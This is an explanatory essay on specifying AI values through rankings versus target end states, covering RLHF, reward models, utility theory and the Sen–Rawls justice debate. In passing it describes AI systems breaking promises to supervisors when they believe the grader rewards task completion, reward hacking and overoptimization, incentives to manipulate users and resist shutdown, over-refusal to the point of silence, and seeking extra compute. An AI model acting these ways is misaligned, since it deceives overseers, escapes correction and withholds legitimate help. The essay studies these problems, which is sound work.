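# Directional objectives and target end states in specifying AI values

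## What a training signal says, and the two kinds compared here

Developers mostly give an AI system its values by training it. They let the system act, score what it did, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The standard they use for scoring is the objective, which takes two broad forms. A directional objective specifies which of two results is better, without specifying a final state. An end-state objective specifies a result, or a set of acceptable results, for the system to reach.

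Both forms are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgments that one output is better than another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In mathematics and programming, developers often instead use a checker that determines whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, credit such checkers with dramatic gains in reasoning but note that they cover only a small part of what people want from language models. The choice between a ranking and a named result affects safety as well as performance, because a badly chosen objective can do more damage as a system gets better at pursuing it.

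### How a signal shapes a policy

The policy of an assistant that summarises documents is the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. For a language model, this means its probabilities over replies. In a round of training, the assistant produces several summaries of a document, and each receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make summaries with high reward more probable and those with low reward less so. After many thousands of rounds, the policy has changed a great deal. The assistant never needs to read the reward as an instruction, because the reward changes the policy by setting the direction and size of each adjustment.

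The RLHF Book's *appendix a definitions* gives the quantity that training tries to raise, the expected return:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $r_0$ to $r_T$ are the rewards at each step of a stretch of behaviour, $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the behaviour that the current policy produces. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained such an assistant on Reddit posts. They gave one reward for each finished summary and set $\gamma$ to 1, so the sum reduced to that single reward and $J$ was the average reward of the summaries the policy produced.

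Nobody can directly measure the quality of a summary, so the reward has to come from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. One old proxy is ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models that had only learned to imitate examples. On pairs from their better, feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. They replaced ROUGE with another proxy, a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict a reward for new outputs. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

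### Rankings, open-ended instructions and named results

A labeller who picks summary A over summary B has expressed about the smallest possible directional objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference, mathematically, as just an ordering of two options, which leaves out the reasons behind it. Many such judgments together make a preference ordering.

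John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number per option can represent an ordering that meets four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, either one is better or both are equally good. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For gambles, continuity requires that preferences vary continuously with the probabilities, and independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two options does not reverse their order.

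The doubtful assumption is completeness, which says that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, in which case their preferences are incomplete.

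When two summaries are tied, meaning exactly as good as each other, fixing a typo in one makes it the better summary. The same fix doesn't help when there is a gap, meaning that a reader cannot rank the two, perhaps because one is accurate but omits the deadline and the other is fuller but gets a name wrong. An ordinary numerical reward cannot represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A reward model therefore ranks or ties every pair of summaries, even when nobody had an opinion about how they compare.

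"Directional" also covers an instruction of a rather different sort: get ever more of something. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summariser that condenses an AI agent's history so that the agent can keep working from the condensed version. Training hides blocks of the history, and a language model judges how accurately and how fully the blocks have come back in a reconstruction. The resulting score, $Q(S)$ for a summary $S$, goes up as the summary preserves more. Raising it alone may favour overly long summaries that keep most of the original, so the reward subtracts a charge for length:

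$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $|S|$ is the length of the summary, $L_{\max}$ the most it may use, and $\lambda$ the price of length.

A comparison between two summaries does not, by itself, need this repair. A reader can prefer 60 words to 30 and also prefer 60 words to 300, so the best length lies somewhere between 30 and 300. "Preserve more" has no point past which more is worse, and it ranks every possible summary, including absurd ones that no one has looked at.

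Training, though, turns local judgments into a directional objective. It needs a reward for summaries that no labeller compared, so it extends those judgments into a score for every summary, which the model is then trained to keep raising. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence of this. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. From judgments about particular pairs, the reward model had learned a general bias towards longer summaries.

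An end-state objective for the same assistant could be that the summary contains five specified facts in under 100 words. This objective needs a success test, a program or rule that decides whether the summary has met the goal. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar test, a checklist of verified facts for each question. Training compares each fact with the claims in a response and labels the fact consistent, contradictory or missing.

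Such an objective can be fully met. A 90-word summary with all five facts passes, and cutting it to 80 words does not improve the result. The objective also places no constraint on what it leaves out, so a summary could contain the five facts plus a false sixth claim and still pass. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its checklist cannot directly constrain what a response contains beyond the listed facts, and adds a separate reward for truthfulness.

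### Content, scoring and effort

The content of an objective, the way developers turn it into a number, and how hard the system pursues that number can vary independently. This makes it easy to credit the objective with properties that come from another part of the training set-up.

Dash and colleagues show how far scoring can move while the content stays fixed. In their example, the user wants a reply that has exactly three bullet points, mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets two of the three requirements earns nothing under a strict test and 2/3 under partial credit. If $Y_k$ is 1 when the response meets requirement $k$ of $K$ and 0 otherwise, the scores are

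$$S_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} Y_k, \qquad S_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k$$

With five facts and the word limit, $K$ is 6. A 90-word summary with four of the facts scores 0 or 5/6, depending on which formula the developers picked. Partial credit ranks the failures, so it gives an end-state objective a direction of improvement that ends at the goal. This helps a system that would otherwise score zero on nearly every attempt and learn nothing. It also rewards incomplete work, and Dash and colleagues measure that drawback by the difference between the two scores.

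Effort is separate again. The reward that Stiennon and colleagues used for a post $x$ and a summary $y$ had two parts:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first part is the reward model's score. The second penalizes the policy for making a summary more probable than the reference model did, where the reference model is the assistant before this training. The logarithm's average over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to get a higher score.

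They then trained a range of policies against the same early version of their reward model, changing only $\beta$. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better than before. With more, labellers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted. Eventually the summaries got worse, and the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave this pattern its usual name in the study of reward models, "overoptimization". In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. They also separate effort from content, by maximising the proxy under a fixed limit on KL divergence. Some researchers call the same thing "reward hacking", but that term is more useful for behaviour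 that earns high reward in a way the designers did not want.

End-state objectives do not limit effort on their own either. With the same target, an assistant could hand over the first summary that passes the test, or it could keep recounting the words, and look for more computing power to do so, to raise its confidence of having passed from 99.9% to 99.99%. Designers who want a system to limit its effort have to build that in, for instance through satisficing (accepting any option that reaches a set standard) or quantilizing (choosing at random among the better options).

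### The goal a trained system ends up with

The training signal described so far is outside the assistant. What the assistant pursues after training is a separate matter, but the word "goal" is used for both. A success metric is the quantity a learning process uses to measure how well things are going. A target state is a state of the world that a system's actions steer towards. For the summariser in training, the reward is the success metric, and the target states are whatever the policy has learned to bring about, perhaps a summary that looks thorough to a hurried reader. After training stops, the assistant receives no more reward but keeps steering towards those states. In a system that keeps learning while in use, learning from the success metric and steering towards target states happen at the same time.

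Designers choose an end-state objective, while a target state belongs to the trained system, and the two need not be of the same kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known video game agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin, which always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. An end-state signal had produced a directional habit, and the training scores could not have revealed this because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward.

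The alignment researcher Alex Turner built on this gap in 2022 to argue more broadly that reward is not the optimization target. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and many people concluded that a capable system trained this way would want reward itself. Turner points out that in policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that Stiennon and colleagues used, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting litter in a bin, and the computation that moved its arm was about litter, training strengthens a disposition to do with litter. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were present and contributed to the action.

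Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, and evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care chiefly about it. What a system ends up wanting is therefore an empirical question, and the answer cannot be deduced from the definition of reinforcement learning.

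According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This objection to Turner's view is strongest for systems that search, while running, for the action that promises the most reward. A milder objection is that Turner's view makes reward sound like a mere push. A system that keeps learning must weigh acting on what it knows against trying something new, and it is hard to explain how it does so without some quantity that it is trying to raise. That fits the view that reward is a success metric but not a target state.

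Turner has since given up one of his supporting arguments. In 2022 he assumed that a system early in training would have no concept of reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models learn the concept from ordinary text before reinforcement learning begins.

The best recent evidence comes from the full paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They used invented documents to teach one copy that the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and to teach the other copy the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only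 by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader steered the late checkpoint far more than the early one. This makes it unsafe to assume that a language model's beliefs about its grader won't affect its behaviour after training. It does not refute Turner's central claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also note that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically during training, so high reward is poor evidence about which one a developer has. An argument that some objective would be safe to maximise therefore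 also needs a premise about what training on that objective produces.

### Three tests

The first test is whether pursuing the objective harder eventually makes things worse for the people it is supposed to serve (overoptimization), and how soon. For the ranking, this means finding the point at which a higher reward starts to mean a worse summary, and for the five facts, finding how bad a summary can be and still pass.

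Another test is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. A program that summarises one document and stops raises little concern, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are concerned with assistants that work across many tasks and add up reward over all of them. Such an assistant has an incentive to manipulate its user into giving instructions that are easier to satisfy. It also has an incentive to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is equivalent to switching to a task that earns no reward. The test is whether an objective creates such incentives, and whether another part of the design can remove them.

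The last test is value change, when the people a system serves come to care about different things over time. A manager who wanted costs in every summary last year may want risks this year. If the manager has learned something about the business, the new preference may be a better-informed version of the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this from cases where people drift, deliberately take up new values, or adapt to bad circumstances, and their later preferences are no better informed. Last year's comparisons and list of five facts reflect neither kind of change. To pass, a system has to adapt to both kinds without nudging the manager towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

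## Deciding what to state: a ranking or an end state

A designer can often rewrite a ranking as an end state, or an end state as a ranking, which makes the choice between them less stark. But the two conversions are not symmetric, and a designer who makes one without noticing can lose information or add an unintended assumption.

### Converting one form into the other

Every end state is a ranking with two levels. If the goal is a summary that states five specified facts in under 100 words, all summaries that pass are tied, and they rank above all those that fail, which are also tied. A score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing therefore captures the whole goal. Partial credit requires a further judgment about which failures are better than others.

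A designer can also get an end state from a ranking. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a best option, or several tied for best. The designer can find one among ten summaries in nine comparisons, by comparing the first two, keeping the better one, comparing that with the third, and so on. Transitivity guarantees that the last summary kept is at least as good as all the others. The designer can then name that summary as the end state, or draw a line lower in the ranking and accept everything above it, which discards the order within the accepted and rejected groups.

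Pooled judgments can break transitivity even when each person is consistent. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, describes three parties who have to rank three principles for distributing welfare:

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Need | Utility | Liberty |
| B | Liberty | Need | Utility |
| C | Utility | Liberty | Need |

Two of the three put need above utility, two put utility above liberty, and two put liberty above need. The majority's ranking goes round in a circle and has no top. Developers who pool the judgments of several labellers run the same risk. Gaps cause a milder problem: the nine comparisons may end with a summary that nothing beats but that does not beat everything else. (Some researchers would leave gaps on purpose, to keep a system willing to shut down.)

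An open-ended ranking may have no best option. If the objective is to summarise as many documents as possible, summarising one more is always better. Valentini makes a similar distinction between theories of justice in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing About Justice?*. For a utilitarian, total welfare can always increase, whereas other theories have a cut-off beyond which "more just" stops making sense.

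Even when a best option exists, it can be hard to find. A language model that picks from 50,000 words and word-pieces at each of 100 places can write about $10^{470}$ different texts. A complete ranking of them has a top, but there are too many texts to find it by checking each one.

A ranking alone also lacks a threshold for what is acceptable and a measure of the distance between options, both of which designers tend to want. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, points out that if the only available notion is "juster", the sentence "slavery is unjust" has no meaning, because nothing marks where injustice begins. Similarly, "summary A is better than summary B" leaves open whether either is fit to send. Designers need a measure of distance to weigh chances. For example, a 50% chance of an improvement is as good as a certain improvement half its size, but a ranking doesn't include the sizes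 of improvements.

### What the utility theorem yields

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gets such a scale out of preferences alone, provided that the preferences cover gambles as well as sure things. Write $A \succsim B$ for "A is at least as good as B", $A \sim B$ for "equally good", and $pA + (1-p)C$ for a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, put the theorem's four conditions into symbols as follows, for all A, B and C:

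- Completeness: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some $p$ from 0 to 1, $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.

Independence is the least obvious of these. In their example, someone prefers an apple to a banana. One coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. Another coin, weighted the same way, gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires this person to prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.

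Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function $u$, the utility, satisfies

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\,u(h_i)$$

where the $h_i$ are the possible outcomes and the $p_i$ their probabilities. The second equation makes a gamble worth the average of its outcomes.

Continuity explains where the numbers come from. The best summary gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If a manager finds a middling summary exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst, the middling summary gets 0.8.

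The numbers are unique only up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. For example, replacing $u$ by $10u + 3$ turns 1, 0.8 and 0 into 13, 11 and 3 without changing any choice. The ratios between differences stay the same, but the zero point changes. The theorem therefore adds a scale to a bare ranking, but it doesn't set a threshold for what is good enough. A designer who wants a threshold has to choose it separately. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that rewards are a kind of notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and gets its meaning from the preferences it helps to represent.

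An end state becomes a directional objective over plans when an agent chooses between them by expected utility. Suppose passing is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The expected utility of any plan is then its probability of passing, so a plan with a 99.99% chance beats one with 99.9%. The goal has only two levels, but there is a better plan to look for until passing is certain. This is why an assistant with a modest length target might still keep recounting its words.

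A designer might combine the two forms by asking for summaries that are as informative as possible but average no more than one error each. Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an average can violate independence. Suppose method A gives five facts and one error per summary, method B gives eight facts and two errors, and method C gives three facts and no errors. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But if C is used for half of the documents, A with C averages four facts and half an error, while B with C averages 5.5 facts and one error, which is within the limit. The option with B is now better, so no utility function represents this objective. A designer who accepts the theorem therefore has to give up some ordinary requests, though this is little reason to call them foolish.

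### A task that step-by-step rewards cannot express

The theorem's utilities apply to whole courses of events, but reinforcement learning often gives reward one step at a time. In principle, the reward for each step could be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues note that this generally requires remembering the whole history. The standard choice is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action (and sometimes on the next situation).

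Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can capture. They considered three types:

- A set of acceptable policies, which sorts ways of behaving into good and bad.
- An order over policies, which can have many levels and can leave some policies unranked.
- An order over trajectories, where a trajectory is a particular sequence of situations and actions. This can express that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is fine, and so is reaching a halfway point within twenty.

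A reward function captures a set of acceptable policies when every policy in the set has a higher expected total reward, after any discounting, than every policy outside it. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have the same expected total as each other.

All three types include tasks that no Markov reward can capture, and one small case is enough to prove it. The case has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take each action exactly once. As an illustration, say that an assistant writes a morning and an evening briefing, each on either costs or risks. The manager wants one of each and doesn't mind the order. Let $c_1$ and $k_1$ be the rewards for covering costs and risks in the morning, and $c_2$ and $k_2$ the rewards in the evening. The acceptable days earn $c_1 + k_2$ and $k_1 + c_2$. The unacceptable ones earn $c_1 + c_2$ and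 $k_1 + k_2$. But

$$(c_1 + k_2) + (k_1 + c_2) = (c_1 + c_2) + (k_1 + k_2)$$

The rewards for the two good days add up to the same total as the rewards for the two bad days, so the good days cannot each score higher than both bad days. For example, a reward of 1 for costs in the morning and 1 for risks in the evening gives that order a total of 2. The reverse order, which is just as acceptable, gets 0, and each repetitive day gets 1. Discounting the evening rewards does not solve the problem, because it reduces both totals equally.

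Both rankings and the end state fail here, so the fault is in the scoring rather than in what the designer chose to state. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a fifth condition that Markov rewards need besides the other four. It allows a shared first step to weaken the preference between two continuations, but not to reverse it. The briefing case violates this condition because risks are the better continuation after a morning on costs, while costs are better after a morning on risks.

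The designer can, for example, include the morning's topic in the evening's situation and reward an evening briefing on a different topic. Or the designer can keep two separate rewards, one counting briefings on costs and one counting briefings on risks, and require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of rewards can pick out any given set of deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. Bowling and colleagues add that using several rewards to express what a single reward cannot means breaking at least one of the conditions.

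A third option is to write the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "this eventually happens and that never does". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that linear temporal logic can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot, and vice versa.

The problem also arises in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the algorithm requires an exact description of the environment,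 and a task with a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both.

This problem mostly doesn't affect a language model that receives one reward for a finished reply, because a labeller who sees both briefings together can prefer the pairs that cover both topics. It does affect systems that act over many steps and receive a reward at each one.

### Can comparisons do without a picture of the best?

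None of this settles which form people should work out first. Political philosophers have argued over a very similar question since the economist Amartya Sen published *The Idea of Justice* in 2009. The book mainly criticizes John Rawls, whose theory sets out principles for a fully just society. Sen argues that a description of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between the available policies.

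In Sen's example, even if the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world, knowing this doesn't help anyone rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh, and people can rank those two without knowing it. People also don't need to know the height of Everest to compare two smaller mountains. According to *Sen on Justice and Rights* (Kamm, 2011), Sen also holds that people can answer some comparative questions without being able to answer all of them. If Sen is right, an AI developer can ask people which reply is better without a theory of the perfect reply.

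Sen has a good case on logic alone. Nine comparisons were enough to find the best of ten summaries without anyone describing it beforehand, and a pass-or-fail test cannot rank two summaries that both fail. His critics mostly question where the comparisons come from, rather than the logic.

Boot uses the mountain example to argue that comparing two things requires a criterion. If the criterion is height, Everest comes first and Mont Blanc beats the Matterhorn. If it is difficulty of climbing, K2 may come first and the Matterhorn may beat Mont Blanc. The same criterion determines which mountain is best and which of any two is better. Justice has several criteria, which need weights, and Boot thinks the purpose of a theory of justice is to work those out. He also draws on A. John Simmons, who argues that people cannot pursue justice piecemeal because its parts depend on one another, so a gain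 in one part may reduce justice overall.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that comparisons need no standard. It is weaker against Sen's narrower claim that we can compare two options without knowing the best one, because a person can understand height without having heard of Everest. A developer therefore needs to tell labellers how to weigh accuracy against completeness, but doesn't need to give them an ideal summary.

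Valentini objects that Sen's examples are too easy. People can see that famine or the subjugation of women is unjust without any theory, so these cases cannot show that one kind of theory is better than another. Theories are useful for harder questions, such as whether arbitrary arrests are worse than widespread destitution. Rawls's principles answer this question by putting basic liberties first. Valentini adds that if justice has a cut-off, people have a practical interest in knowing where it is, because knowing this helps them decide whether to keep reforming or to protect what they have. A ranking alone cannot supply that cut-off. Pablo Gilabert, who independently developed a partly overlapping critique, also defends ambitious theories of justice, as long as their users think carefully about what is feasible.

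Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, agrees that complex comparisons draw on ideal principles. Many citizens of liberal countries believe that men and women are already fully equal, and she argues that a critic needs a standard of complete equality to prove them wrong. Sen could answer that pointing to one available improvement would refute them just as well, but her argument about paths is harder to answer.

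### How a series of improvements can end on a lower peak

Robeyns asks the reader to score societies from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully just. Society is now at A, which scores 50, and can move to B or S. B leads to C and S leads to T, but society cannot get from B to T.

| Route | Now | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Through S | 50 | 55 | 95 |

Reformers who compare only the next steps will choose B, since it gains 20 points and S gains only 5. They then improve matters again and reach 80. Although every step was an improvement, they are now stuck 15 points below where they could have been. Robeyns concludes that reformers need a map with the final goal marked on it.

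Her numbers support a weaker claim. The figure of 100 plays no part in the choice. The reformers need to know that B leads to C, that S leads to T, and that T is better than C. These are still comparisons, but of whole routes, much like an order over trajectories. Ranking the next steps one at a time fails, but Sen's method still works if the person comparing looks far enough ahead.

Looking ahead does ask for more than a ranking once the future is uncertain. Suppose that B is sure to lead to C, while S leads to T with probability $q$ and otherwise stays at 55. The expected score through S is

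$$95q + 55(1-q) = 55 + 40q$$

which beats 80 only if $q$ is above 62.5%. Time matters too. The route through S costs 15 points a year for as long as the first stage lasts, and gains 15 a year afterwards. If years simply add up, it pays only when the second stage lasts longer than the first. Both sums need meaningful distances between states, and it is far from obvious that anyone can measure justice that finely.

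The philosopher Jacob Barrett distinguishes two ways for local improvement to go wrong. In what he calls transitional complexity, one change sets back another, as the move to B does. In combinatorial complexity, two changes are each good alone but bad together. For example, adding either the deadline or the budget improves a summary, but adding both may push it past the word limit. A labeller who judged the edits separately would approve both.

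### Does RLHF show that Sen was right?

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, applies this dispute to AI. He defines ideal theory as trying to describe perfect justice before acting on it, and non-ideal theory as working directly on present problems. He argues that RLHF is non-ideal theory in practice. Annotators pick the better or less harmful of two replies, and nobody measures how far either falls short of perfection. Developers patch failures as they turn up, write rules that mostly list things to avoid, and expect to revise them.

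He contrasts this with earlier work on fairness in machine learning, which often did start from an ideal. In a perfectly just society, race would be irrelevant to most decisions, so some developers left it out of their models' data. Other details, such as postcodes, still revealed it, and without the data on race developers found it harder to detect and correct the unfairness. Moving closer to the ideal in one respect had made matters worse. This is good evidence against targeting a single feature of a perfect world. It is weaker evidence against using a full theory of the ideal, which might have shown that the feature only makes sense alongside the others.

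Pattison takes the problem of lower peaks seriously, but doubts that an ideal would solve it. He argues that the right ideal will change as AI takes on a larger role, so a fixed one would misdirect people and a changing one would lose its value as a long-term guide. He suggests replacing the image of a mountain with that of a pit of injustice, which people can climb out of in many ways. That is plausible near the bottom, where almost any improvement will do, but further up people would again have to choose between B and S.

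Pattison points to steady improvement in language models as a sign that the non-ideal approach works. The improvement is real but is weak evidence for Sen's claim that the ideal is redundant. Most of the gains Pattison cites are in resisting toxic and dangerous requests, and Sen's critics already grant that people can recognise flagrant wrongs without an ideal. The dispute is over cases where principles conflict, and Pattison reports that models give inconsistent moral answers in those cases, which vary with the language of the question.

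A developer would also see steady improvement on the way to a lower peak. Scores of 50, 70 and 80 look like success to anyone who has never seen T. To tell the difference, someone would have to develop a rival system by another route and compare where the two end up.

RLHF also stops resembling Sen's method after the comparisons are collected. Sen leaves some pairs unranked, but a reward model ranks every reply. Training then pushes towards the highest score, so the scores imply a best reply whether or not anyone has pictured one. Pattison answers that generalising from examples is not the same as holding an ideal. He is right that nobody endorsed the top-scoring reply, but that lack of endorsement is the problem. When Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser hard enough towards high reward-model scores, people disliked the summaries.

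Pattison gives the example of models that stop answering users at all after too many rounds of training for harmlessness. He takes this to show that training teaches models to avoid harm and does not give them an ideal of justice. But the example also shows what can happen when a system follows a direction without an end state, since silence is less harmful than almost any answer. Developers can fix this by adding comparisons between refusals and useful replies, but only because they already have some idea of what an assistant is for.

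The record of RLHF best fits Robeyns's view that theorists spend too much effort on perfect justice and too little on feasible improvements, even though the perfect case still has its uses. She keeps this claim while rejecting Sen's stronger one. Pattison reaches a similar view. He expects ideals to matter again when AI systems plan over long periods, where local judgments may give up lasting benefits for quick ones; when they are supposed to do good as well as avoid harm, and someone has to decide what good to promote; and when they face deep moral conflicts, such as individual freedom against collective welfare.

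Developers can already write such ideals down in constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises replies according to written principles. The researchers described the original 16 principles as chosen ad hoc. Pattison counts the method as non-ideal, but its design would allow a developer to include a full theory of justice among the principles.

### Aiming for a place to steer from

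Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a middle position for societies about to build AI far more capable than people. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. MacAskill thinks their record is poor, because each generation's utopia has tended to look dreadful to later ones. The opposite approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, is to fix the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill doubts that this would work when many huge problems arrive together. It gives no way to decide whether to speed AI up for medicine and wealth or slow it down for wisdom and security, and it may lead societies to favour quick wins over what matters in the long run.

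Forethought uses "viatopia" (roughly "by way of this place") to mean a halfway stage that leaves society well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see the point of a good education.

With Robeyns's numbers, this means scoring a state by what people can still reach from it, so B scores 80 and S scores 95, although B is the better place to live today. Viatopia is formally an end-state objective because it specifies a set of acceptable states. But we judge those states by the futures they leave open, and no one has to describe the final state.

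MacAskill argues that we can identify states on track for a near-best future without first ranking the futures, by looking for things that help reach almost any of them. He compares these to Rawls's primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. His examples for a society include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for steering well: keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, and making this arrangement stable enough that no one can easily overturn it.

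How far this works depends on whether those goods are as neutral as they look. Stability and open options conflict, because a structure that is hard to overturn closes off some futures. Open options also include terrible ones. Forethought presents the list as provisional and leaves the concrete design for later essays, so for now the idea is more useful for ruling out bad targets than for choosing between decent ones.

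The equivalent in specifying an AI system's values would be to aim for a state in which people can still notice mistakes and change the objective. The manager could then revise the list of five facts when values change. Proposals to have AI systems learn moral progress itself go further. Overoptimization remains a danger, because training needs a measure of how open the future is, and any such measure is a proxy. For example, an assistant rewarded for the number of options it leaves the manager could score highly by never finishing a summary.

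## Turning pairwise comparisons into a reward

Whatever values a developer specifies, the training algorithm needs a number for each reply. In a game, the score provides that number, but generated text has no built-in reward, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Developers have to build one from human data.

The usual method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared short clips of behaviour by simulated robots and game-playing programs. The researchers estimated that 5,000 judgments took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

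### From two summaries to a trained policy

For an assistant that summarises documents, RLHF runs as follows:

1. Developers give a document to the reference model, which has usually already learned to imitate good examples, and sample two summaries from it.
2. A labeller reads both summaries and picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such judgments. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number.
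4. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model and writes summaries of new documents. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score minus a KL penalty. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that the method starts from comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone and politeness also rarely have a single correct answer to imitate.

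### From win frequencies to scores

Suppose 100 labellers compare summary A with summary B, and 73 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this frequency into a difference between two scores. It assumes that each summary has a score $r$, and that the probability of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

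Solving for the gap between the scores gives

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \log\frac{73}{27} \approx 0.99$$

A 73% win rate is therefore a gap of about 1 point. Chess ratings work in a similar way.

| Gap in score | How often the higher-scoring summary wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Christiano and colleagues applied the same formula to stretches of behaviour. *B-Pref* (2021) describes their method as scoring each stretch by adding up the learned rewards at each step.

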